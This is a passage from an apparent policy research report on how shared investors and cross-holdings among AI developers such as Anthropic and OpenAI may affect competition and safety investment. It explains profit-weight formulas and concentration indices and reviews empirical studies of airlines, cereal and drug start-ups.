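The position could change if fund managers began to act together on AI safety. For example, several of them might sign a pledge to slow the development of the most powerful models, then vote against directors who refused. Even if they had good reasons, as the coal investors may have had, a coordinated effort to reduce several competitors' output could break the law under the Texas theory. Vanguard has already promised to avoid some of the methods such an effort would require.

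### Influence spread over many deals

Vaithyanathan argues that merger law overlooks power built up gradually. Authorities in four jurisdictions reviewed eight deals between AI companies and large technology companies and found that nearly all of them fell outside merger law. An investor can stay below the threshold in each deal and still supply a developer's money, chips and customers. Contracts signed while a developer is small can also make it dependent before any authority has the power to act.

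Amazon, for example, holds stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI. A test of control measures how much power Amazon has over Anthropic. The OpenAI stake adds nothing to that power, although it may well affect how Amazon wants the two companies to compete. Merger law may not apply at all to supply contracts such as SpaceX's agreement to provide Anthropic with computing, which Jing values at $45 billion.

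Microsoft's later history with OpenAI fits the argument less well. The CMA gave weight to OpenAI's growing independence in computing. In the October 2025 restructuring, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over new computing capacity but received ordinary shares. Vaithyanathan reads this as a new form of dependence. But the computing contracts had been one of Microsoft's main ways of putting pressure on OpenAI, which now has more suppliers and more investors than when the CMA made its decision.

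A wider test would also catch ordinary investment, which Vaithyanathan accepts is a real drawback. Developers have needed hundreds of outside investors, and many of them also give advice, hold information rights or have a commercial relationship with the developer. If every investment with one of these ties required a review, the delay would hurt small funds and small developers more than Google, which can afford the lawyers.

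Brazil's experience supports both sides. Its low threshold for minority stakes applied to an investment fund's purchase of 5% of AZ Quest, a Brazilian asset manager, completed in January 2022. The parties did not notify the deal until July 2025 and had to reach a settlement with CADE over the delay. Critics of a wider test have this kind of modest financial investment in mind. Yet the Inflection case shows that an authority can selectively call in an unusual deal, examine it and let it through within about two months of ordering notification.

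American merger law already covers non-voting stakes in competitors, so the obstacle there is proof. A plaintiff would need to show that Google competes less hard, or probably will, because it owns part of Anthropic, and that the loss of competition is large enough to matter in a market that also includes OpenAI, Meta and others.

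## How does shared ownership change the way companies compete?

A company has less to gain from beating a rival if the people who control it also profit when the rival does well. Economists have a formula for the strength of this effect, but the result depends heavily on how much influence each shareholder has over the company's decisions, which is very hard to measure.

### The profit-weight formula

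Economists usually assume that a company maximises its own profit because its shareholders want it to. That reasoning fails when the shareholders also own part of a competitor. Rotemberg (1984), in *Financial transaction costs and industrial performance*, instead modelled managers who try to maximise their shareholders' returns from all of the shareholders' investments. Shareholders with different investments disagree about what the company should do, so the manager takes a weighted average of their interests.

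The manager's aim then comes down to the company's own profit plus w times the rival's profit, where w is the profit weight. Salop and O'Brien (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, wrote w in the form that economists still use. For the weight that company i puts on the profit of company j, the formula is:

w = sum of (control in i × stake in j) ÷ sum of (control in i × stake in i)

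Both sums run over all shareholders of company i. A stake is a share of a company's profits, and control is influence over its decisions. A shareholder adds to the numerator only if it has both some control over company i and a stake in company j.

Suppose an investor owns 20% of each of two laboratories, A and B. Each laboratory's founder owns the remaining 80% and has no stake in the other laboratory. Suppose also that control is proportional to shares, so the investor has 20% of the control over A.

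- The top of the fraction is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, all of it from the investor. A's founder adds nothing, having no stake in B.
- The bottom is 0.2 × 0.2 for the investor plus 0.8 × 0.8 for the founder, which makes 0.68.
- The profit weight is 0.04 ÷ 0.68, or about 0.06.

Laboratory A would therefore give up $1 of its own profit only if B gained more than $17. That is close to ordinary rivalry. But the result changes completely with different assumptions about the other 80% of A, even though the investor's stakes stay the same:

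| Other 80% of laboratory A | Who has control | w |
|---|---|---|
| One founder | Proportional to shares | 0.06 |
| Eight people with 10% each | Proportional to shares | 0.33 |
| Eighty people with 1% each | Proportional to shares | 0.83 |
| 8,000 people with 0.01% each | Proportional to shares | Almost 1 |
| One founder | The founder alone, because the investor's shares carry no votes | 0 |
| One founder | The founder alone, because 80% wins every vote | 0 |

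The weight approaches 1 when the other owners are tiny because the formula multiplies each person's control by their stake. Someone with 0.01% of the shares has almost none of either, so even 8,000 such people add very little to the denominator. The weight then depends almost entirely on the investor, who gains equally from either laboratory's profits.

Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2019), in *Common Ownership in America*, give an extreme example in which a few investors each own 1% of two competitors, and people who own shares in only one company hold the rest in tiny amounts. The formula gives a weight of 1, meaning each company values its rival's profit as much as its own, so the two would behave like a monopoly, however few of these shared investors there are. If the investors owned 2% of the second company instead, the first would value its rival's profit at twice its own. It could then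 benefit the shared investors by transferring money to the rival, which economists call tunnelling.

The first and last rows of the table describe the same shares. Under proportional control, the investor has a small say, but a founder with 80% of the votes could ignore the investor entirely. Backus and colleagues know of no model of shareholder voting that produces proportional control. Researchers use it partly because it resembles one vote per share and partly because they have no obvious alternative.

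*Theory and Measurement of Common Ownership* (Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson, 2020) tests the effect of giving large shareholders more or less control than their shares imply. For large American companies in 2017, the average weight hardly changed. In the example of the two laboratories, the weight would change a good deal, since w is 0.11 if control rises with the square root of a shareholding and 0.015 if it rises with the square. The assumption about control probably matters most at companies with one dominant owner.

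Two companies can also weight each other's profits differently. *Cross-Border Ownership and Input Access* (2026), a study of the lithium industry, includes the case of a refiner that two partners own equally, one of which also owns all of a competitor. Under proportional control, the shared refiner values the competitor's profit as highly as its own. The competitor values the shared refiner's profit at only half its own, because its owner receives every dollar the competitor earns but only 50 cents of each dollar the refiner earns. The study uses proportional control throughout and describes it as an approximation.

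### Cross-holdings and silent stakes

A cross-holding requires fewer assumptions, because the company itself receives part of its rival's profit. Google held 13.4% of Anthropic at the stock market debut, which corresponds to a profit weight of 0.134, while Anthropic's weight towards Google was zero.

If the investor had votes or informal influence, the target's aims would change too. Hunold and Schluetter, who study stakes between suppliers and customers, model influence by assuming that the target takes account of the investor's profits. The effect is the same as if the target owned part of the investor.

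In economics, a silent financial interest is a stake that brings a claim on profits but no influence. If the investor with 20% of each laboratory has no influence over either, its shares don't change how they compete. But a silent stake in B does affect how A competes if its holder controls A, because the formula combines control over one company with a claim on the other's profits.

López and Vives (2016), in *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy*, derive weights for several such arrangements. Applied to two laboratories, their formulas give three different results for stakes of 20%:

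- If each laboratory buys a non-voting 20% of the other, w is 0.20.
- If each founder swaps 20% of their own laboratory for 20% of the other and the swapped shares are silent, w is 0.25. Each founder controls one laboratory and has 0.8 of its profits and 0.2 of the other's.
- If the founders make the same swap and control is proportional to shares, w is 0.47. Each laboratory now also takes account of the other founder, who earns most of their money from its competitor.

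A profit weight affects prices by adding a hidden cost to each sale. Suppose laboratory A sells a subscription for $60 that costs it $40 to provide. A loses 3% of its sales for every 1% it raises the price, so $60 is its most profitable price if it considers only its own profit. Laboratory B earns $20 on each of its subscriptions, and half of the customers A gains come from B.

If A buys 13.4% of B, each new customer costs A's shareholders another $1.34 on average (half of B's $20, multiplied by 0.134). Under Backus and colleagues' pricing formula for this kind of competition, A's best price rises by 3.4%, to about $62, if B's price stays the same. B might then raise its price too, because its main competitor has become more expensive.

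The effect shrinks if A's customers can also turn to companies other than B. If only a tenth of the customers that A gains come from B, A's price rises by just 40 cents. In a calibrated example in *Common Ownership in America*, adding a competitor that has no owners in common with the others, such as a private or foreign company, greatly weakened the effect of common ownership on prices.

### The modified concentration index

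Competition authorities often use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) to measure how concentrated a market is. The index adds up the squares of the companies' market shares, so two laboratories with 50% each score 50² + 50² = 5,000, and a monopoly scores 10,000. The two laboratories would still score 5,000 if they had the same owners, because the index doesn't account for shared ownership.

The economists Bresnahan and Salop developed a modified version, the MHHI, in 1986 to study joint ventures. It starts with the ordinary index and, for each company i and each of its rivals j, adds w × (market share of i) × (market share of j), where w is the weight i puts on j. In the example with the founders, A's weight on B is about 0.0588, which adds 0.0588 × 50 × 50, or 147 points. B's weight on A adds the same, so the MHHI is about 5,294.

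If the founders' shares belonged to thousands of tiny holders, the weights would approach 1 and the MHHI would approach 10,000, the score of a monopoly. A single 13.4% cross-holding, with no other shared owners, would add 335 points. That is more than the investor's two 20% stakes add when the founders keep their shares, even though the cross-holding affects only one laboratory.

For comparison, under the 2023 American merger guidelines, the authorities presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the ordinary index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. This presumption covers full mergers, so it would not automatically apply to an investor with 20% of each laboratory, but it suggests that 294 points is a noticeable change.

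The MHHI can also predict profit margins if companies choose how much to produce and then sell at whatever price the market will pay, which economists call Cournot competition. The average margin, as a fraction of price, equals the MHHI (on a scale from 0 to 1) divided by the price sensitivity of total demand. If a 1% price rise reduces demand by 2%, the two laboratories' margin is 25% with separate owners and 26.5% with the shared investor. The price of a product that costs $75 to make would rise from $100 to about $102.

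Backus and colleagues warn that this relationship may not hold under other kinds of competition. When companies set prices and sell different products, as A and B did in the subscription example, a researcher who compares prices with the MHHI can find an effect of common ownership where none exists. The index also depends on market shares, which change when companies compete less hard, so it is partly a result of the competition it is used to explain. Calculating it also requires deciding what counts as the market. Backus and colleagues recommend studying the profit weights directly.

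AI developers don't fit either model neatly. They publish prices for access to AI models that differ in quality, but they also commit to computing capacity years in advance, which limits how much they can sell. An MHHI for the AI industry would therefore be a rough indicator at best.

### Why research differs from pricing

A price cut mainly takes customers from a rival, but research can also help the rival. Competitors learn from published papers, employees who change jobs and each other's products. Economists call these benefits spillovers. A company that cares only about its own profit ignores them, so it may reject research that would be worthwhile for the industry as a whole.

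Suppose a project would cost laboratory A $100 million and save it $80 million. Laboratory B could copy the results and save $60 million. If the laboratories had separate owners, A would turn the project down because it would lose $20 million. If shared ownership led A to value each dollar of B's profit at 50 cents, A would count B's savings as worth $30 million. The total benefit to A would then be $110 million, and it would go ahead.

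The same weight can also stop a project. Suppose A could spend $100 million on a better model that would bring in $150 million and cut B's profit by $120 million. With separate owners, A would build the model and gain $50 million. With a weight of 0.5, A would subtract $60 million from that gain for B's loss and decide not to build it. At a weight of 0.06, A would make the same choice about each project as with separate owners.

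López and Vives examine this trade-off in a model in which identical companies decide how much to produce and how much to spend on research that lowers their costs. Some of the savings reach their competitors. López and Vives then increase the profit weight and find that the effect depends on how much knowledge spills over, provided that demand has a fairly ordinary shape:

| Spillovers | Effect on research | Effect on output |
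|---|---|---|
| Low | Falls | Falls |
| Intermediate | Rises | Falls |
| High | Rises | Rises |

Customers benefit only if output rises, since the companies must lower their prices to sell more. In the intermediate case, common ownership increases both research and prices, so more research doesn't prove that customers are better off. But if research falls, customers are worse off in this model, because output can't rise unless research does. López and Vives get similar results when companies compete on price.

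In markets with fewer competitors, spillovers generally have to be larger before common ownership increases research or output, so López and Vives expect benefits mainly in markets that are not too concentrated. Frontier AI may have large spillovers, but it has few leading developers. López and Vives cite a 2013 study by Bloom and colleagues, which found that American companies' research was worth at least twice as much to society as to the companies that paid for it. Spillovers were especially important in high-technology industries such as computing. This supports the optimistic case for AI, but it doesn't show that the spillovers are large enough to offset the concentration.

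Common owners might also cut duplicated work. If A and B are each about to spend $100 million on the same problem, someone who owns part of both would prefer them to solve it once and share the answer. The saving could pay for other research. But a second attempt isn't always a waste, because two teams may try different methods and one may succeed where the other fails.

The European Commission took a less favourable view of common ownership when it examined the merger of the chemicals companies Dow and DuPont in 2017. It found that several large makers of agricultural chemicals had many shareholders in common. In a passage that López and Vives quote, the Commission took this as a sign that competition to innovate in crop protection "should be less intense" than in an industry without common shareholders. The Commission inferred this effect from the ownership pattern, much as users of the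 formula do.

Shared owners may also discourage companies from entering a new market. *Free entry* (Vives and Vravosinos, 2024) models existing companies with owners in common that are deciding whether to enter a market. In most cases, more common ownership leads to less entry and weaker competition, and society is worse off. The main exception is an industry where the average cost falls substantially as a company grows, since it can then be cheaper for a few large companies to serve everyone. AI partly fits this description because a developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it. But the total cost of running the model rises with every user, so it's unclear how far the exception applies.

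### How would shareholders influence managers?

The main objection to the theory of common ownership is that no one has shown how diversified shareholders get managers to act on their wider interests. An index fund may own a few per cent of hundreds of companies, and its staff don't set any of those companies' prices. *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (O'Brien, 2019) argues that economists still don't know how ownership turns into control, and that the empirical work that started the debate is poorly connected to economic theory.

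Market data can't easily fill this gap. Backus and colleagues point out that an industry may have a handful of companies and several thousand investors, so even someone who knew every profit weight exactly could not work out how much control each investor had.

The formula also gives some implausible results. Backus and colleagues calculate that the average weight for S&P 500 companies rose from just over 0.2 in 1980 to almost 0.7 in 2017, mainly because investors' portfolios became more alike as index investing grew. The formula implies that by 2017, more than 10% of the companies had a reason to divert profits to another company in the index. Backus and colleagues call these predictions "unrealistically strong" and conclude that the theory lacks a good account of who controls companies. Between a third and a half of the variation in their weights came from differences in how concentrated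 each company's shareholders were, and this concentration affects the weights only because of the formula's assumption about control.

But ordinary rivalry also requires an assumption about control. Most large companies have many diversified shareholders, and for w to be exactly zero, managers would have to ignore all of them and serve only the shareholders who own no shares in competitors. Backus and colleagues find that hard to justify in the same framework. It may be more natural to assume that managers sometimes ignore their shareholders and pursue their own interests, which the formula also allows.

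Shared ownership may affect competition through managers' pay, without anyone giving an instruction. In *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives*, Antón, Ederer and colleagues (2021) start from the fact that cutting costs takes effort, and managers work harder at it when their pay rises steeply with the company's performance. Lower costs lead the company to produce more, which brings down prices and can reduce the whole industry's profits. An investor who owns only that company still wants the steep pay, but one who also owns its competitors may be better off if pay rises less steeply.

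This model only requires common owners to approve, or fail to oppose, a contract that rewards the manager less strongly for performance. The manager doesn't need to know who the shareholders are or what else they own. Nobody has to discuss prices, and the companies don't have to coordinate.

The evidence on pay fits this account. Antón and colleagues found that managers' incentives were less sensitive to performance at companies with more common ownership. They used regressions that follow companies over time and compared changes between groups of companies. In the paper's 2018 version, they also reported that managers' wealth depended more on performance when the largest shareholders did not have large stakes in competitors. These findings support the claim that common ownership affects managers' incentives, but they don't establish whether prices then rise.

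Pay probably matters less at a developer whose founders own many of its shares, because their wealth already depends on the company's success.

Shareholders can also use their votes. Backus and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Matvos and Ostrovsky of how institutional investors voted on mergers. Some voted for deals that appeared to reduce the value of their shares in the buyer when they stood to gain from their shares in the target. These investors were considering their whole portfolio, as the theory predicts. But shareholders vote on mergers and directors, and almost never on prices or research budgets, so the finding provides little evidence about everyday competition.

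Common owners could also weaken competition by doing nothing. An investor with a large stake in one company has a reason to complain about high costs, demand a new product or try to replace a manager who avoids a price war. If the investor also owns stakes in its competitors, it has less reason to intervene. The managers may then make less effort, which weakens competition even though no shareholder asked for that.

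The problem with this explanation is that small shareholders are usually passive too, even those who own no competitors. A company with thousands of tiny owners might be slow to cut costs because none of them has enough at stake to intervene. To show that common ownership is the cause, a researcher would have to compare commonly owned companies with similar companies whose large shareholders own no competitors, not just with companies that have an active owner.

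Several frontier developers also have a founder or a trust with special voting rights, which makes the standard calculation unsuitable for them. Backus and colleagues left Alphabet and Facebook out of their figures for that reason. If a founder holds most of the votes and owns no part of a rival, w is close to zero however many shares index funds hold, unless the founder chooses to listen to them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust fits the model even less well. If its trustees alone controlled Anthropic, the denominator would be zero, because they have no financial interest in the company, and w would be undefined.

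## What has been measured in industries where rivals share owners?

Most studies of the effects of shared ownership cover large listed companies, and economists still disagree about the results. Studies of start-ups are closer to the AI case, because venture investors choose which companies to fund and often sit on their boards. In drug development, a start-up that has fallen behind a competitor is less likely to continue its project if the two share an investor.

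### Air fares

American airlines are the best-known example. Their fares and passenger numbers are public, and each route is a separate market. An airline may face a rival with many of the same shareholders on one route and an independent rival on another, so researchers can compare its fares on the two. Anything that affects the whole airline, such as the price of fuel, does not distort the comparison.

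Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2017), in *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, applied this approach to fares from 2001 to 2014. They measured common ownership on each route with the modified concentration index and found that fares on the average route were 3–7% higher than they would have been with separate owners. That is a large effect in an industry whose average net profit margin was 4% in 2015. Passenger numbers fell where common ownership rose, which counts against the possibility that investors had simply bought into airlines whose routes were becoming more popular.

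The investment manager BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a rival, Barclays Global Investors, provided a stronger test. The combined company held larger stakes in several competing airlines. Airline shares were a tiny part of either manager's portfolio, so BlackRock is unlikely to have made the purchase because of how it expected fares to change. Fares rose more on routes where the merger had increased common ownership more.

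Azar and colleagues estimated from this pattern that common ownership as a whole raised fares by 10–12%. The merger alone added about half a percent, or $1.50 on a $300 ticket. The larger figure is less certain because it extrapolates from a small change in ownership to all the common ownership in the industry, assuming that the effect grows in proportion.

The *Journal of Finance* published the airline study in 2018 and a rebuttal, *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, in 2022. The rebuttal's main criticism is that the index depends partly on market shares, which fares affect. To test this, Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022) rebuilt the index in two ways, first with real market shares and artificial ownership data, then with real ownership data and market shares held fixed at a single date. Fares rose with the first version but not with the second,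 so they concluded that market shares explained the original result.

Azar and colleagues replied that the version with frozen shares mishandled airlines that joined or left a route. If two airlines each carried half the passengers on a route and one left, Dennis and colleagues' method kept the remaining airline's share at 50% instead of raising it to 100%. The index therefore changed with the number of airlines, even when ownership stayed the same. In *A Refutation of “Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects”* (2022), Azar and colleagues measured changes in ownership only between airlines that were on the route in two consecutive quarters. Fares again rose with common ownership, and the link was stronger than in their original estimates.

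The reply answers the criticism about market shares but doesn't prove that shared owners caused the higher fares. Investors' reasons for buying airline stock could still distort these comparisons, and Azar and colleagues don't claim that the comparisons show causation. The causal argument depends mainly on the BlackRock merger.

Researchers also disagree about how to treat bankruptcies. At least one major airline was in bankruptcy in half of the quarters studied, and shareholders usually lose control of a bankrupt company to its lenders. Dennis and colleagues found a much weaker link between common ownership and fares when their calculations gave those shareholders no control or no claim on profits. Tecu (2021) replies in *“Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership” at Seven Years* that the link becomes stronger if researchers leave out the bankruptcies altogether. Tecu co-wrote the original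 study, and BlackRock commissioned some of the research criticising it.

Other economists have modelled how passengers choose flights and how airlines set fares. Kennedy and colleagues found no effect of common ownership with this method, while Park and Seo did. *Common Ownership*, a research review by Ederer and Tecu (2025), also describes a model in which Azar and Ribeiro found an effect, but a much smaller one than if managers fully served their shareholders' wider interests. In a model by Ruiz-Pérez, airlines considered their shareholders' other investments when deciding which routes to enter, but then set fares to maximise their own profits. If that is right, common ownership raises fares mainly by keeping competitors off a route.

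The type of owner may matter too. An investor with shares in every industry partly owns companies that buy plane tickets for their staff and so benefit from low fares. Azar and Vives (2025), in *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, found that fares rose with shared ownership among airlines and fell with shared ownership between airlines and companies in other industries. Common ownership by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street was associated with lower fares, though not statistically significantly in every version of the test, while common ownership by other shareholders was associated with higher fares. These results shift the concern from index funds to investors with large holdings in a single industry.

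### Cereal and other markets

In *Common Ownership and Competition in the Ready-To-Eat Cereal Industry*, Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021) found no sign that shared owners raised cereal prices. They used supermarket scanner data from six American cities from 2007 to 2017. The four largest companies sold about 85% of the cereal, and the extent of shared ownership varied among them. For example, the Kellogg Foundation, which had no stakes in competitors, owned more than 30% of Kellogg's in 2000 and just under 20% in 2017.

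Their test works backwards from prices to costs. Suppose a box of cereal sells for $4. If ordinary rivalry implies a profit of $1.50 per box, the box must cost $2.50 to make and sell. If common ownership implies a profit of $2, it must cost $2. Backus and colleagues then checked whether the costs each theory implied changed with things that shouldn't affect them. For instance, a competitor's new cereal may force down the price of corn flakes, but it doesn't change the cost of making them, so a theory that implies it does is probably wrong.

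The assumption of ordinary rivalry fit better in this test. Backus and colleagues could reject that managers acted on 30% or more of the incentive that common ownership gave them. For example, if shareholdings implied a profit weight of 0.5, the companies behaved as if the weight were below 0.15. The test couldn't distinguish smaller weights from zero, so a modest effect remains possible. It also relies on an accurate model of what shoppers would buy at different prices, and it covers only how companies price cereal, not whether they launch new cereals.

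Backus and colleagues applied the kind of regression used in the original airline study to cereal and found slightly lower prices where common ownership was higher. They draw no conclusion from this because the method does not suit products that differ as much as cereals do.

Ederer and Tecu's review covers several other industries. Azar, Raina and Schmalz found that banks with more owners in common paid depositors less interest, but Grundl and Gramlich found no significant link. Liu and Yao linked common ownership to higher hospital prices. Newham and colleagues studied drugs that were losing their legal protection and found that fewer makers of generic copies entered the market when common ownership was higher. Koch and colleagues compared many industries and found no consistent link with prices or profits, though Ederer and Tecu doubt that such different industries are comparable.

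The largest estimates of harm from common ownership should not count as separate evidence that it causes harm. Ederer and Pellegrino calculated that common ownership destroyed between 3.5% and 13.2% of the total value that American public companies created for buyers and owners in 2021. Their model assumes that shareholders' other investments influence managers' decisions, and it estimates how much harm would follow if they do.

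### How owners reached managers

Executive pay is the best-documented route by which common owners might weaken competition. In the study described in the previous section, Antón and colleagues found that managers' rewards depended less on performance at companies with more common ownership. Ederer and Tecu quantify this effect, reporting that a chief executive's wealth is 10.5% less sensitive to performance at a company at the 75th percentile of common ownership than at one at the 25th.

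The link persisted when a competitor joined the S&P 500, which increases common ownership for reasons unrelated to the first company's pay policy.

Some earlier studies reached the opposite result by looking at executives' annual pay instead of their total wealth, which Tecu considers the better measure. Critics have also argued that common owners should want every company to cut its costs, because the company would gain more than its competitors lost. Antón and colleagues show with a model that this isn't always true. In the model, weaker incentives raise costs, and higher costs raise prices without necessarily raising profit margins, so studies that look only at margins could miss the harm.

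Some shareholders have intervened more directly. Shekita collected thirty cases in which common owners tried to influence companies, and Ederer and Tecu describe several:

- Investors urged airlines to limit their capacity during calls about company results.
- BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street voted against Nelson Peltz, an activist investor who reportedly wanted DuPont to grow faster. All three also owned shares in its competitors.
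- Common owners sometimes appear to have brought the managers of competing companies together for discussions.

Tecu adds that common owners met shale oil executives and wrote to them to discourage higher production, and that the executives seem to have listened.

These cases are evidence that investors sometimes act on their ties, but a list of known interventions can't show how common interventions are. BlackRock alone had discussions with more than 2,500 companies in 2023. The motives are also uncertain, since a shareholder could have opposed Peltz simply because they thought his plan was bad for DuPont.

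Evidence on shared directors is more recent. Gopalan, Li and Zaldokas (2024) found that a company's prices and profit margins rose after it began sharing a director with a competitor. Poberejsky (2024) found that companies that shared directors performed better and patented inventions in fields further from each other's, which reduced duplication and competition. But companies may appoint a shared director because they already plan to specialise, so the appointment isn't necessarily the cause.

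### Start-ups with the same investor

Li, Liu and Taylor (2023), in *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency*, followed individual projects at drug start-ups. In an earlier version, Li and colleagues reported that 39% of the start-ups shared a venture investor with a close competitor.

When a start-up makes progress on a drug, a rival developing a similar one may reconsider its own project, whether or not the two share an investor. Li and colleagues found that the start-up that had fallen behind was less likely to advance its drug, and less likely to obtain more venture capital, if it shared an investor with the leader.

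An investor could have two reasons to hold back the weaker project. Paying for both may waste money, and a second drug would compete with the first. Li and colleagues found signs of both motives. The effect was larger where research cost more, as expected if investors want to avoid duplicate spending. It was also larger where the technologies were more similar and there was less existing competition, which is consistent with investors protecting the leader's market. In the paper's earlier version, the harm to competition occurred only in certain circumstances, such as markets with few competitors and investors with larger stakes.

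The paper's emphasis changed between versions. The earlier version opened with the finding that shared investors "stifle competition", though only in limited circumstances. The published version concludes that they appear to benefit society overall. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own publication, investors can move money to the more promising start-up and get the other to work on something that doesn't overlap.

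Nobody can observe what the abandoned drugs would have achieved, which weakens this favourable conclusion. A second drug might have helped patients who couldn't take the first, or lowered its price. But an investor in both companies knows more about each, and may recognise a failing project sooner than an outsider would. Some of the projects that shared investors stopped would probably have failed anyway.

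Close supervision by an investor seems to narrow research in a similar way. ProMarket, a website about competition policy, describes a study in which drug start-ups with very active venture investors worked on fewer diseases. If two of an investor's companies were developing leukaemia treatments, for example, the investor might press one to choose a different disease. This would reduce the risk to the investor's portfolio, but the start-up might have to give up its best opportunity.

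Research on medical device companies provides evidence of a different problem, the leaking of information. In *Exposed*, Pahnke, McDonald and colleagues (2015) studied 22 years of data on companies that made devices for minimally invasive procedures. Start-ups linked to competitors through their investors tended to innovate less.

The pattern was consistent with investors passing what they learned from one company to another. According to a University of Washington summary, the danger to a start-up was greater if the investor had invested less in it, because investors were more likely to help companies in which they had invested more. The danger was also greater if the investor was new to the industry, because an investor learns most from its first company in a field and can use that knowledge to help the next one.

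Pahnke and colleagues inferred these leaks from the results without observing the conversations. A start-up that accepts money from a competitor's investor may have had few other offers, in which case it might have innovated less anyway.

Leccese found that start-ups raised more money, and were more likely to obtain further funding, if their investor had already backed a company in the same line of business. The company funded first was often worse off, unless the investor backed both in the same year. This fits Pahnke and colleagues' account of information moving from an investor's first company to its next, but investors may also choose better the second time.

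The order of investment could matter in AI because some shared investors, including Sequoia, backed OpenAI years before Anthropic. If Leccese's pattern held, Anthropic would be more likely to benefit than OpenAI. But there is little sign that OpenAI lost funding as a result, given how much it has raised.

These studies also help explain why researchers disagree about shared venture investors. Grennan and Lowry (2024), in *How Common Venture Capital Investors Are Reshaping the Startup Landscape*, are optimistic and stress the value of shared knowledge. Grennan's research with Eldar on venture capitalists who serve on several boards, described earlier, also found benefits for start-ups. The same information can help the company that receives it and harm the company it came from, so a study of the average start-up may find a gain even if some founders have good reason to keep their plans from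 their investors.

### Research at large companies

At large companies, the effect of common owners on research seems to depend on how similar the companies' technologies and products are. Antón, Ederer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Innovation: The Bright Side of Common Ownership?* with more than 30,000 annual records of listed American companies. They measured the similarity of technologies by comparing companies' patents, and the similarity of products by comparing the words companies used to describe their businesses in annual reports.

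The paper illustrates the difference with IBM and three other technology companies. The scores below come from earlier research by Bloom and colleagues, who measured product similarity by comparing the industries in which companies made their sales. Higher scores mean greater similarity.

| Companies | Technology | Products |
|---|---|---|
| IBM and Intel | 0.76 | 0.01 |
| IBM and Motorola | 0.46 | 0.01 |
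| IBM and Apple | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Average pair in the sample | 0.038 | 0.015 |

IBM and Intel could learn a lot from each other's research but sold different products. A shareholder in both would benefit if IBM's inventions helped Intel. IBM and Apple also used similar technology but competed for customers, so Apple might learn from an IBM invention and also lose some sales to it.

Across their sample, Antón and colleagues found that common ownership went with higher research spending and more valuable patents where companies had similar technologies, and with lower spending and less valuable patents where they had similar products. The two effects roughly cancelled out in research spending and in patents weighted by citations from later patents. Raising the profit weight between companies by 0.15, a typical difference in the data, increased predicted innovation at about half of the companies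 and reduced it at the other half.

The researchers also used the BlackRock merger to test whether common ownership affects innovation. They found limited evidence that it led to better patents where firms' technologies were similar, but no evidence that it increased research spending. They also found no robust evidence that common ownership between product rivals reduced innovation. They leave open whether the wider pattern is causal.

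OpenAI and Anthropic are more like IBM and Apple than IBM and Intel, because they use similar technology and sell similar products. The two effects would therefore work against each other, and the study can't be used to predict which would be stronger. Patents may also be a poor measure of AI research, because developers publish much of it freely or keep it secret.

### Harm to people outside the market

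None of these studies measured accidents, pollution or unsafe products, so they provide almost no direct evidence about safety. The closest evidence concerns oil and gas. Ederer and Tecu cite cases from Shekita's catalogue in which common owners urged companies to set emission targets. Azar and Vives cite research by Condon on oil companies that adopted such targets after common owners lobbied them.

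The example shows why a diversified investor might care about harm to outsiders, although a company can set a target without reducing its emissions. Climate damage can reduce the value of the investor's shares in farming, insurance or property companies. An investor who owns only an oil company has less reason to worry about that. But the diversified investor's incentive extends only to harm that affects the value of their other shares. If pollution makes people ill without reducing any company's profits, a diversified investor has no more financial reason than anyone else to prevent it.

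The same request can also raise prices and reduce harm. If shale companies pump less oil, they may charge more for it, and customers will burn less. This would appear as a harm of common ownership in a study of fuel prices but might appear as a benefit in a study of emissions. The coal lawsuit *Texas v. BlackRock* concerns a similar conflict.

### What carries over to AI developers

The drug studies suggest that shared investors matter more when there are few competitors, and frontier AI has only a few leading companies. But the small number of companies also makes any effect in AI harder to measure. Airline researchers could compare thousands of fares across routes with different levels of common ownership. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for many of the same customers worldwide, and they don't have different shareholders in separate markets. A researcher could compare their behaviour before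 and after an investor bought shares in both, but new models, new chips and new competitors would have changed the market at the same time.

Prices are also harder to compare over time for AI models than for airline seats. A seat from Chicago to Denver was much the same product in 2001 and 2014, but an AI model can be out of date within a year. Even if the price of using a model halved as shared ownership increased, it might have fallen further with separate owners. Researchers would have to adjust for quality and computing costs, both of which change quickly.

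Founder control makes the airline results less relevant to AI developers. Azar and colleagues found that the effect of shared ownership came from each airline's largest shareholders and from long-term ones. They found no significant effect when they assumed that very small or short-term shareholders had control. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lets its investors choose most of the board, so a venture fund with a small stake in each has less influence than the largest shareholder of an ordinary airline.

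Drug start-ups depend on their investors for the next round of funding, so a shared investor can stop a project by refusing to pay. AI developers need far more money, which gives investors more reason to avoid paying for the same research twice. But the largest developers have hundreds of investors, and Anthropic can now sell shares to the public, so no single venture fund could stop OpenAI or Anthropic from training a model by withholding its money. A smaller laboratory that relies on two or three funds is in much the same position as a drug start-up.

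A very large investor could have more power. Antón and colleagues cite a 2018 report in *The Economist* on SoftBank's Vision Fund, which had bought large stakes in competing ride-hailing companies and allegedly used its influence to reduce competition between them. SoftBank now owns part of OpenAI, but it has no known stake in Anthropic.

Google's stake in Anthropic is a cross-holding, meaning that one competitor owns part of another, whereas the airline, cereal and start-up studies concern outside investors with shares in two competitors. Doubts about whether index funds influence managers therefore don't apply to Google's stake. But estimates based on airlines' shareholders can't be used to work out whether the stake makes Google compete less hard with Anthropic, or by how much.

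## Would shared owners make AI developers race less and invest more in safety?

Models of an AI race suggest that shared ownership would slow developers if it made each of them value its rivals' success. The effect would be large only if the ties linked all the leading developers and influenced the people who control them. Existing ties fall well short of that, and they could also weaken competition to sell safer products.

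### Enmity in a race to build AI

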